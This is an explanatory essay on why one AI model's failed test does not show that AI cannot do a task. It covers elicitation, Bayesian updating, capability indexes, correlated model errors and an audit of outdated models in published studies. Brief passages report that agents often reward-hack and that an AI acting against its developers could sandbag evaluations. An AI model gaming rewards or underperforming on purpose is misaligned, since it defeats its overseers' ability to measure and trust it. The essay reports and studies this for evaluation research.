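# Why one AI model's failure does not show that a task is beyond AI

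## What one failed test shows about AI in general

A failed test shows that one AI system failed a task on one date, with one set of instructions and one amount of computing time. The result may change if any of these change, so the failure does not show that AI in general cannot do the task, although people often conclude that it does.

Most of these systems are large language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use the word "model" loosely, sometimes for the whole product. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use it for one mathematical function, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. A chatbot also needs a program that cuts text into tokens,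 a rule for choosing among the scored tokens, hidden instructions from the company, and filters on inputs and outputs. Harding and Sharadin count these other parts among the conditions of the test.

The *configuration* of a test is everything the tester chooses besides the task. It includes the model's version and its tier, such as free or paid access, or a small or large model. It also includes the prompt, which is the text the user types, and the reasoning setting, which controls whether and for how long the model works through a problem before answering. A token budget limits how much text the model may process or produce. Some testers also supply tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model those tools, a memory and the ability to take repeated turns. Someone who types one question into a free chatbot also chooses a configuration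 by accepting the default settings.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score measures *performance*, which is how the model did on a given test. *Capability* is what the model can do under some workable configuration, even one nobody has tried yet. The distinction goes back to 1965, when the linguist Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. Psychologists routinely apply it to people. For example, a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply it unevenly to language models, and are much quicker to suspect that a good score hides a lack of ability than that a bad score hides an ability.

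One example concerns sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where the verb must agree with a subject many words back. An early study found that people handled these better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When a later researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. Lampinen was doing *elicitation*, which means finding a configuration in which a model shows what it can do. The difference between a model's measured performance and its performance under the best known configuration is the *elicitation gap*.

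### From one failed run to "AI cannot do it"

People often merge three claims that need very different amounts of evidence:

- This run failed.
- This model cannot do the task.
- No available AI can do the task.

A failed run shows only that one model, in one configuration, failed the test. To conclude that the model can't do the task, the tester has to assume that the test was sound, so that a system able to do the task would have passed, and that the configuration was near the model's best. To conclude that AI as a whole can't do the task (a *class-level claim*), the tester must also assume that the model was near the best available for it. Testers seldom state these assumptions, and any of them can be false.

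Tests go wrong in dull ways. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, may be perfectly able to do a job and still fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, hits a limit on requests or gets stuck on a badly built web page, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, random variation in the output and mistakes by the software that reads the answer, and for these reasons treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Some test sets even guarantee failure by design. Their writers collect questions that a particular model gets wrong, and that model then scores zero on the finished set however able it is. (Faults in benchmarks have a section of their own below.)

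A sound test can still use a configuration that hides a model's ability. The largest effect among the cases collected here comes from computer security. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A project called Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold. The model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, so the original 5% was not its limit.

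Adding a few lines to a prompt can sometimes turn a model's failure into success. In 2020 a tester found that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they made sense. When asked how many eyes the sun has, for example, it said one. An OpenAI employee then added a short introduction telling the model to answer nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a follow-up blog post that used more examples, reports that the model then caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions but accepted only 29 of 36 sensible ones. The test was small and homemade, and the author adjusted the prompt while using it. Still, the original failure, which had looked like an inability to tell sense from nonsense, happened mostly because the model had not been told to point out nonsense.

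The result of a test also depends on which model is tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compares two systems on a commonsense test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. BERT, released in 2018, scored slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a newer model of a very similar design, scored 96%. A researcher who tested only BERT could have accurately reported that it failed, but would have been wrong to conclude that language models cannot do the task. Bowman found that many papers of the time drew this kind of conclusion about current systems from the failures of older ones.

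All these premises can fail together in one study. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a made-up but typical case. A clinical paper published in 2026 tests GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old OpenAI model, with a bare prompt and no reasoning option, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news headline shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it reasonably believes this of AI in general. *Frontier Lag* adds a caution that applies to every example above: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A better model in a better configuration might also have failed, and the study doesn't show whether it would have.

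### What successes and failures can prove

If one system really does a task once, the claim that no AI can do it is false. This conclusion needs none of the assumptions about configuration or model that are needed to generalize from a failure. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review process to publication. The run cost about $1,000, of which development accounted for $25, and a human stepped in once, when the agent lost track of where some credentials were. One run is too small a sample to estimate how often agents succeed at this, but it is enough to show that an agent can do nearly all of the task by itself.

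The same point fits in a formula. Write *s*(*m*, *c*) for the share of attempts on which model *m* succeeds, over the long run, when the rest of the configuration is *c*. Let *m*₀ and *c*₀ be the model and configuration that someone tested. Then:

*s*(*m*₀, *c*₀) ≤ max over *c* of *s*(*m*₀, *c*) ≤ max over *m* and *c* of *s*(*m*, *c*)

On the left is the performance in the test, in the middle the best that this model can do, and on the right the best that any available model can do. A measured result is therefore a floor under the other two quantities and never a ceiling over them. With a success rate of 40% on the left, the best available AI succeeds at least 40% of the time. With a rate of zero, the formula says only that the best available AI succeeds at least 0% of the time, which would be true of any system whatever. (Over a handful of attempts luck can push the measured share above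 or below the long-run one, so the inequality holds strictly only for the latter.)

The maximum must be taken only over workable configurations, because otherwise a prompt containing the answer would make every model count as capable of any task. Harding and Sharadin count only runs in which the output is best explained as an attempt at the task, and they offer a behavioural check for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question should not. A model instructed to always answer 57 would fail this check.

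This check matters because successes can mislead too. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so its good score there was poor evidence of causal reasoning. They also cite a study of BERT, whose high scores on tests of logical entailment came largely from shortcuts, such as treating a conclusion as proven when it shared enough words with the premises. In their survey of long, realistic tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it, is common when agents run without supervision. A success that passes the check shows that AI can do the task, but it doesn't show that AI can do it reliably, and few people would want to depend on an agent that succeeds once in fifty tries.

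Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model, and later scaffolds, further training or longer prompts may bring out more. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that evaluations cannot reliably forecast what future models will do. The usual plan is to watch for milder "precursor" abilities, but they see no guarantee that these will appear before the dangerous ones. They are most doubtful about evaluations of systems that might act on their own against their developers' wishes, since such a system could use abilities that its testers never found, or underperform on purpose.

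Developers accept at least that a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The idea is older than the frameworks and appears as a heading in the writer Gwern's 2020 essay *GPT 3*: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence".

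### How far a failure should change an opinion

One model's failure therefore does not prove that other models or configurations would fail, but it can still be strong evidence that they would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how strong. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that some available system can do a certain task. A tester tries the task with a weak setup, such as an old small model and one short prompt. If no capable system exists, the setup is certain to fail. If one does exist, suppose the setup still fails 60% of the time. Out of a hundred such tasks, a capable system exists for fifty, and the weak setup fails on thirty of those. No capable system exists for the other fifty, and the setup fails on all of them. Thirty of the eighty failures, or 37.5%, are therefore on tasks that some system can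 do. The failed test lowers the estimate only from 50% to 37.5%, so it is weak evidence that the task is beyond AI.

A strong setup uses one of the best models available, with tools, a generous budget and a carefully developed prompt. If it fails on only 10% of the tasks that some AI system can do, the hundred tasks now produce fifty-five failures, five of them on such tasks. The probability that some system can do a task this setup failed therefore drops to about 9%. In general, if *p* is the probability before the test that a capable system exists, and *f* is the chance that the setup fails even though one does, the probability after a failure is *pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*).

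| Setup | Chance of failure if a capable system exists | Estimate after one failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Could never succeed (a text-only model asked to read an X-ray image) | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 60% | 37.5% |
| Strong | 10% | about 9% |

The middle column depends on the three premises. Suppose a capable system exists, and the chance is 80% that the test is sound, 70% that the configuration is good enough and 70% that the model is. If these are independent, all three hold only 39% of the time, which gives a failure rate of about 60%, even though none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. To get the failure rate down to 10%, each premise has to hold about 96% or 97% of the time, so a tester has to improve all three.

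The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who was 90% sure that a capable system existed should still put the chance at about 47% after the strong setup fails. Running the weak setup ten more times would not help much, because the same small model tends to fail for the same reason each time (a later section covers the statistics of repeated attempts). The same rule applies to doubtful successes. If memorised answers or cheating would produce a false pass 5% of the time when no capable system exists, a pass by the weak setup raises the estimate from 50% to about 89%. It remains short of certainty until someone rules out those explanations.

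### Whether "AI cannot do this" is still a testable claim

Critics fairly object that if a defender of AI can answer every failure with "you used the wrong prompt" or "try the newer model", then no result could count against the claim that AI can do something, and the claim is empty.

As the table shows, failures do count as evidence, in proportion to the strength of the setup, and a well-documented failure of a strong setup should change most people's minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the step from failure to inability as an inference to the best explanation, which holds unless another explanation is at least as good and is compatible with the model having the ability. The paper's example is the trouble that language models had in counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct view of the letters, in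 which case the failure has more to do with how the model receives the word than with how it reasons. If that explanation is right, a model that can count should do better when the word is spelled out with spaces between the letters. An alternative explanation that makes no such prediction deserves very little weight.

A pattern of failures is also harder to explain away than a single failure. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models across a family of ordering problems. Strong models did reasonably well within a limited range of complexity, but even they failed to meet the paper's standard for the family as a whole. One badly worded question cannot produce that pattern. The finding is good evidence that the tested models lacked a general method under the test conditions, but extending it to every configuration or every model still requires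 the other premises.

People who must argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous have spelled out those premises most fully. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. It breaks that claim into smaller ones that can be checked against evidence, about which attacks matter, which test tasks represent them, and whether the test conditions were good enough for a failure to be informative. It also lists "defeaters", the specific ways in which the argument could be wrong. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which the model must fail the tasks even after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here examples of how to do those tasks. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can fully establish such premises. They are probably right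 if the aim is a guarantee against catastrophe, but most statements about what AI cannot do require much less than a guarantee.

The claim "AI cannot do this" has no date, budget or list of systems, so it is hard to say what would refute it. A more testable claim would be "As of 1 December 2026, no model on public sale completes this task in more than one attempt in ten, using any published scaffold and up to $500 an attempt." One properly checked counterexample would refute that claim, and every strong setup that fails makes it more credible. The claim needs a budget because the cost of success varies widely. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which its Claude models wrote a working C compiler, at roughly $20,000, which is too much to spend on each of several hundred benchmark tasks.

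Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept a limited claim of this kind. They write that to judge whether people could misuse a current model, evaluators need to consider only what people could get it to do, and that this is possible in principle if the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are leaked or openly released, attackers can fine-tune the model as freely as the evaluators can, and the evaluators lose that advantage.

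## How abilities differ from one model to another

Models released on the same day can differ greatly in ability, and the simplest reason is size. A larger model has more weights, so it can store more facts and patterns. It also costs more to run, so companies sell small versions too. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested all three on FrontierMath, its set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Nano solved 8%, mini 19% and the full model 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Nano scored lowest even though it ran on a higher reasoning setting than the other two.

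Models of the same size also differ in ability because developers train them differently. A model learns little about subjects that rarely appear in its training text. After training on this text, most developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and nobody knows exactly how far the gains carry over to skills the developer did not train. Developers also decide whether a model accepts only text or also images, audio or video, and a model that accepts images may still be bad at interpreting them.

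### One scale for many benchmarks

A tester needs a ranking of models to judge whether one that failed a task was near the best available. A single benchmark ranks models poorly, because within one to three years the best ones usually score too high on it to be told apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general ability, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of the company's researchers helped write it.

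The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. A statistical fit takes all the scores together and estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the expected score rises as ability increases. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on grids, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

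| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, rather than having someone set it in advance. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second gets a higher difficulty. A new model tested only on the second benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as models tested only on the first.

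The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 nano then gets about 139 and GPT-5 mini 142. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends carry little information, and it publishes an uncertainty range for each estimate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. A five-point gap near the bottom may not reflect the same difference in ability as a five-point gap near the top. This is a good reason not to read much into distances, but testers can mostly ignore the problem if they only want to know which models are near the front.

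### What the single number leaves out

An index like this is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this by comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, so the pattern also holds across fields.

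Some of this agreement between benchmarks arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that cover many years of models will rank them in much the same order. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in its own figures. The same limit applies to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which found a strong common factor across 14 benchmarks, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The correlation is probably weaker among models released at about the same time.

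Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains once the common factor is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation among models. The first such sum, on which every major benchmark counts positively, accounts for about half the variance. Much of the rest looks like noise, but there is a second, weaker component. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The post calls it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude, while the bottom five were all OpenAI models. It suggests the pattern arose because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The component is only borderline significant, and its extreme cases are models from 2024 and 2025,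 so the particular strengths may have changed since. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three and another that found one.

The post offers two explanations for the common factor. One is that a single ability underlies every skill. The other is that the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that do everything. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores, but they lead to different choices of model for a test. If there is one underlying ability, the model with the highest ECI is a sensible choice for almost any task, but if the skills are separate, a lower-ranked model may be better for a task that its developer worked on. The Claude pattern is, as the post says, slight evidence for separate skills.

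Epoch AI also publishes indexes for single fields. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, which does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. A tester who uses the general index to pick a model for finding software flaws is therefore relying almost entirely on evidence from other fields.

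### What a second model's failure adds

An index for one field is still an average, and two models with the same average can solve different tasks. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 55, and both solve 40 of them:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 40 | 20 |
| A fails | 15 | 25 |

Of 100 tasks, model A solves 60, model B solves 55, and both solve 40, so together they solve 60 + 55 − 40 = 75. B is weaker overall, yet it solves 15 of the 40 tasks that A failed. If the two models' errors were independent, B would solve the same share of A's failures as of all tasks, which is 55%, or 22 of the 40.

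Because of this shortfall, B's failure adds less evidence to A's. Suppose each of these 100 tasks can be done by some available system. On feasible tasks like these, A fails 40% of the time and both models fail 25% of the time. Now take a new task that has a 50% chance of being feasible for some system. By the formula in the previous section, A's failure lowers that estimate to about 29%, and B's failure lowers it further to 20%. If the models' errors were independent, both would fail on only 18% of feasible tasks, and the estimate would drop to about 15%. If B never solved anything that A missed, B's failure would leave the estimate at 29%.

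Real models can overlap much more than A and B do. By October 2025, Epoch AI had run GPT-5 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems, and it had solved 134 of them at least once. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could also search the web, had solved 142 in 16 runs. Epoch AI's counts imply that ChatGPT Agent solved only 18 of the 156 problems that GPT-5 never solved. If their errors had been independent, it would have been expected to solve about 76 of them.

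Different models' failures probably overlap more than they would if they were independent mainly because some problems are much harder than others for any solver. Independence would mean that the tasks one model fails are no harder for another model than any other task, which is rarely true. Even two systems with nothing in common would both fail on the hardest problems. When failures overlap for this reason, a second model's failure is a fairly good sign that the task is hard, though it adds less evidence to the first failure than it would if the two were independent.

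Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once. The best single run had solved 29%. Most of the gain came from repetition, since GPT-5's 32 runs together reached 46% and the other systems added 11 points. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups and found that at least two groups had solved 140 of the 165 problems. It concluded that if one model can solve a problem, another probably can too. The count somewhat overstates how alike different models are, because a few models appear in more than one group. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 of the 25 problems that only one group solved, which Epoch AI thinks is likely due to its web search, so the difference is partly one of tools.

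Chance also makes two systems look more different than they are. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in the ChatGPT web app and six in Epoch AI's own scaffold, but only four problems were solved both times. A comparison based on one run per model would count differences like these as differences in ability.

A new model may solve a problem that every earlier model has failed. Before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four that no model had solved before. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had solved 88% of the problems in a corrected edition of the tier, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). An audit had found errors in 42% of the original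 FrontierMath problems, whereas Epoch AI's calculation in October 2025 had allowed for 10%. Every model may therefore have failed some of the problems because the problems themselves contained errors.

### Shared mistakes and disagreements

Models often fail on the same tasks and in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

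| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Test results from the best models of three companies may therefore not be three independent pieces of evidence. Some pairs made nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

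These percentages don't directly measure shared weaknesses. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and would attract people too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. The study covers older models and short questions, so the figures for today's agents on long tasks could be quite different.

Shared errors also cause problems when one model grades another. In the same study, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it would have made a mistake. So a capable model can appear to fail because its grader is weaker.

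Leading models still disagree often. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study from the fact-checking company Lenz, cites work by Yang and Wang in which leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions in two reasoning benchmarks. Lenz also asked five systems with web search to rate the same 1,000 claims from its users on a five-step scale from "True" to "False". The systems were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5.

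On the 997 claims with usable answers from all five systems, the systems were unanimous only 37% of the time. Many of the disagreements were small, such as "True" against "Mostly True". But on 23% of claims, two systems were at least two steps apart, and on 34 claims one answered "True" and another "False". The most similar pair, Gemini and Grok, gave the same verdict 76% of the time, while the least similar, Gemini and Sonar, did so 49% of the time. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly gave no usable answer on 145 claims, and for all but three of them the results listed under its name come from another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8.

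The study does not measure error, because it has no correct answers to check the verdicts against. If one system answers "True" and another "False", at least one is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. One system could be right every time while the others dissent. All five could also agree and be wrong, and the findings on shared errors make this more likely than it sounds. The study does show that someone who gets a mistaken verdict from one of these systems has a fair chance of getting a different verdict from another.

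### When 200 networks fail together

In September 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that AI is worse than people at recognising shapes. ABC Color's headline, *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026), applied the claim to artificial intelligence as a whole. The reports were based on a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 neural networks. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes. Others kept a texture, such as fur, but had no recognisable outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object. Every network did worse than the people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

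The failure of several networks on a silhouette task that people could do looks like much better evidence that the task is beyond AI than one model's failure would be. The people's success shows that the silhouettes contained enough information, which rules out a common fault in tests. Because several networks failed, a quirk of one is unlikely to explain the result.

The kinds of networks the team tested matter more than the number. The press reports don't name the networks or show that a current frontier model was included. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions that networks labelled cats "crossword puzzle", which is one of the thousand fixed labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. At least some of the networks were therefore probably image classifiers, programs that pick a label from a list. The models behind current chatbots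 can at least try to follow an instruction to ignore texture and to reason about what an outline might be, which a classifier cannot do.

Testing more networks of the same kind would not settle whether any available AI system can recognise silhouettes as well as people do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one can, but that there is a 30% chance that every image classifier fails anyway for a shared reason. The chance that all the tested classifiers fail is then at least 30%, however many a team tests. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that a capable system exists should therefore still think it at least about 23% likely, even after 200 failures. Lowering that estimate further would require tests of a different kind of system or a good explanation of why the networks fail.

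Researchers disagree about why image-recognition networks rely on texture. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the design of feed-forward convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches and pass information in only one direction. Kayyam argues that more data will not fix the problem. If so, the failure of a few such networks is strong evidence about all of them, including untested ones, but very weak evidence about other designs. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the *iScience* paper's leading explanation is training. Texture is a reliable guide to the label in ordinary photographs, so networks learn to use it. Developers could change the training, and some evidence suggests that this would help. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes vision models that, after fine-tuning, did best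 on the same kinds of contours that people find easiest, with no change to their one-way design, although contours are a simpler test than silhouettes of cats.

The weakness may not be equally severe in all vision models. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests them on pairs of images that keep the same local textures but rearrange the parts into different objects, and finds that some models use the whole shape better than others. The gap between models and people can still be large. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five of the best networks identified objects by shape in 35% of trials, compared with 87% for people, when the pictures lacked shading and other depth cues. Only the people were told to go by shape, but the paper argues that this cannot explain the gap, because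 the networks' shape and texture answers together made up only 61% of trials, still below the 87% for people.

A more direct test of the headline would be to give the *iScience* pictures to several current frontier models and ask them to name each object from its outline. The general claim would be false if even one model matched people. If they all fell well short, after a serious effort to get their best performance, that would be stronger evidence about AI today than results from another 200 image classifiers.

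## Old models in published studies, and what retesting finds

The newspaper reports on shape recognition did not show that anyone had tested a current frontier model. Published studies of language models often have the same limitation. Researchers choose a model, test it, write up the results and wait for a journal to publish them, and by then companies have usually released better models.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap in *Frontier Lag*, their audit of academic papers. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. They kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result. An AI model from DeepSeek selected the papers by reading their titles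 and abstracts, and the two researchers checked a sample by hand. For 12,668 of the papers, they could match the tested model to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale of general ability described in the previous section.

### How far behind the tested models are

For each of these papers, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the ECI of the best model tested from the ECI of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of the gaps fell between 1.12 and 16.72 points. About one paper in six had tested the best model available.

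A gap of 10.45 ECI points is nearly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. Its effect on test scores depends on the task. By the formula in the previous section, GPT-5 should score 72% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and a model 10.45 points below it should score 23%. On WeirdML, where scores rise more slowly with ability, the same two models should score 59% and 39%. The gap equals roughly ten months of progress, since the ECI of the best available model rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026.

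The figure of 10.45 rests on a guess about when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For all other papers they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. An earlier assumed date makes the gap smaller, because the best model of that earlier date was weaker. They repeated the calculation with other assumptions:

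| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

For the 746 scored papers that stated a usable test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but these papers may not be typical. 28% of the medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of the coding papers, and researchers who record their test dates may take more care over which model they use. The audit doesn't report what the 180-day assumption would have given for the same 746 papers, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the assumption rather than the kind of paper. The direction of the result is solid, since the gap stayed positive under every assumption and on two other scales of model ability, but its size could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

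Vague model names cause a similar problem. Many papers say only that they tested "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. The audit counts an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned the model by date, the median gap fell only slightly, to 9.01. The choice of model matters much more for the papers that look most out of date. According to the audit, the best model tested in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of those papers name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others just say "ChatGPT", and some of them may well have tested a newer model.

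The gap also grew, by about 4.07 points for each year of publication. The best models improved by 12.5 points a year, so the models in published tests improved about two-thirds as fast. Researchers moved to newer models slowly. GPT-4 was the most common model in papers from the start of 2024 until the autumn of 2025, when GPT-4o replaced it. Part of the growth in the gap was probably unavoidable. In 2023 there were few models to choose from, and 95% of that year's scored papers had either tested the best model or were exactly 12.63 points behind, the distance from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. A paper from 2026 can be much further behind because there are more old models to test.

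### Old models, smaller models and missing settings

A paper can fall behind the frontier by testing an old model, testing a weaker member of a current family, or using poor settings. Gringras and Salahshoor call the first two *temporal lag* and *tier lag*. They cannot measure the effect of settings directly, so they count how often papers fail to report the settings used.

To measure tier lag, the study looked for papers that tested one model when the same company also offered a stronger one released within 90 days of it, such as papers that tested GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. It found 4,014 such papers, with a median gap of 12.63 points between the tested model and the stronger one. The gap had to be positive because a paper counted only if a stronger model existed, so only the size of the gap is informative.

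Even the size depends heavily on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The versions in Epoch AI's data have dates exactly 90 days apart, so the pair just qualifies. OpenAI gives a release date for GPT-4 that is one day earlier, which would disqualify the pair, and with that date the median falls to 8.54. On another ability scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier gap is zero. The audit therefore gives good evidence that many researchers tested GPT-3.5 when they could have tested GPT-4, but a poor estimate of what choosing a smaller model costs today. (Free and paid access have a section of their own below.)

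Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or about 1.2%, reported every setting that applied to their model, though the rate was higher in 2026, at 3%. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning setting, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Among full texts on models that can use tools, 5.6% said whether the model had access to them. Papers reported prompting more often, with 71.9% of full texts describing the approach.

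If a paper doesn't mention the reasoning setting, readers can't tell whether it used the best one, so these figures don't establish that the tests were weak. Reporting may be somewhat better in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues, which found that about half of 159 medical papers in highly ranked journals gave the date when the researchers queried the model.

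The audit uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to illustrate how the losses could combine. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and applies nine downgrades in turn, such as turning off reasoning or taking away tools. Each downgrade multiplies the score by some fraction, and the final score is 9.9%. Even nine downgrades that each kept 90% of the score would together keep only 39% of it. But only three of the nine fractions come from direct comparisons on this benchmark, and each of those comparisons also involves a change of model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six from related results and assumed that the losses were independent. The example shows how modest handicaps could produce a very low score, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

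### From the tested model to "AI"

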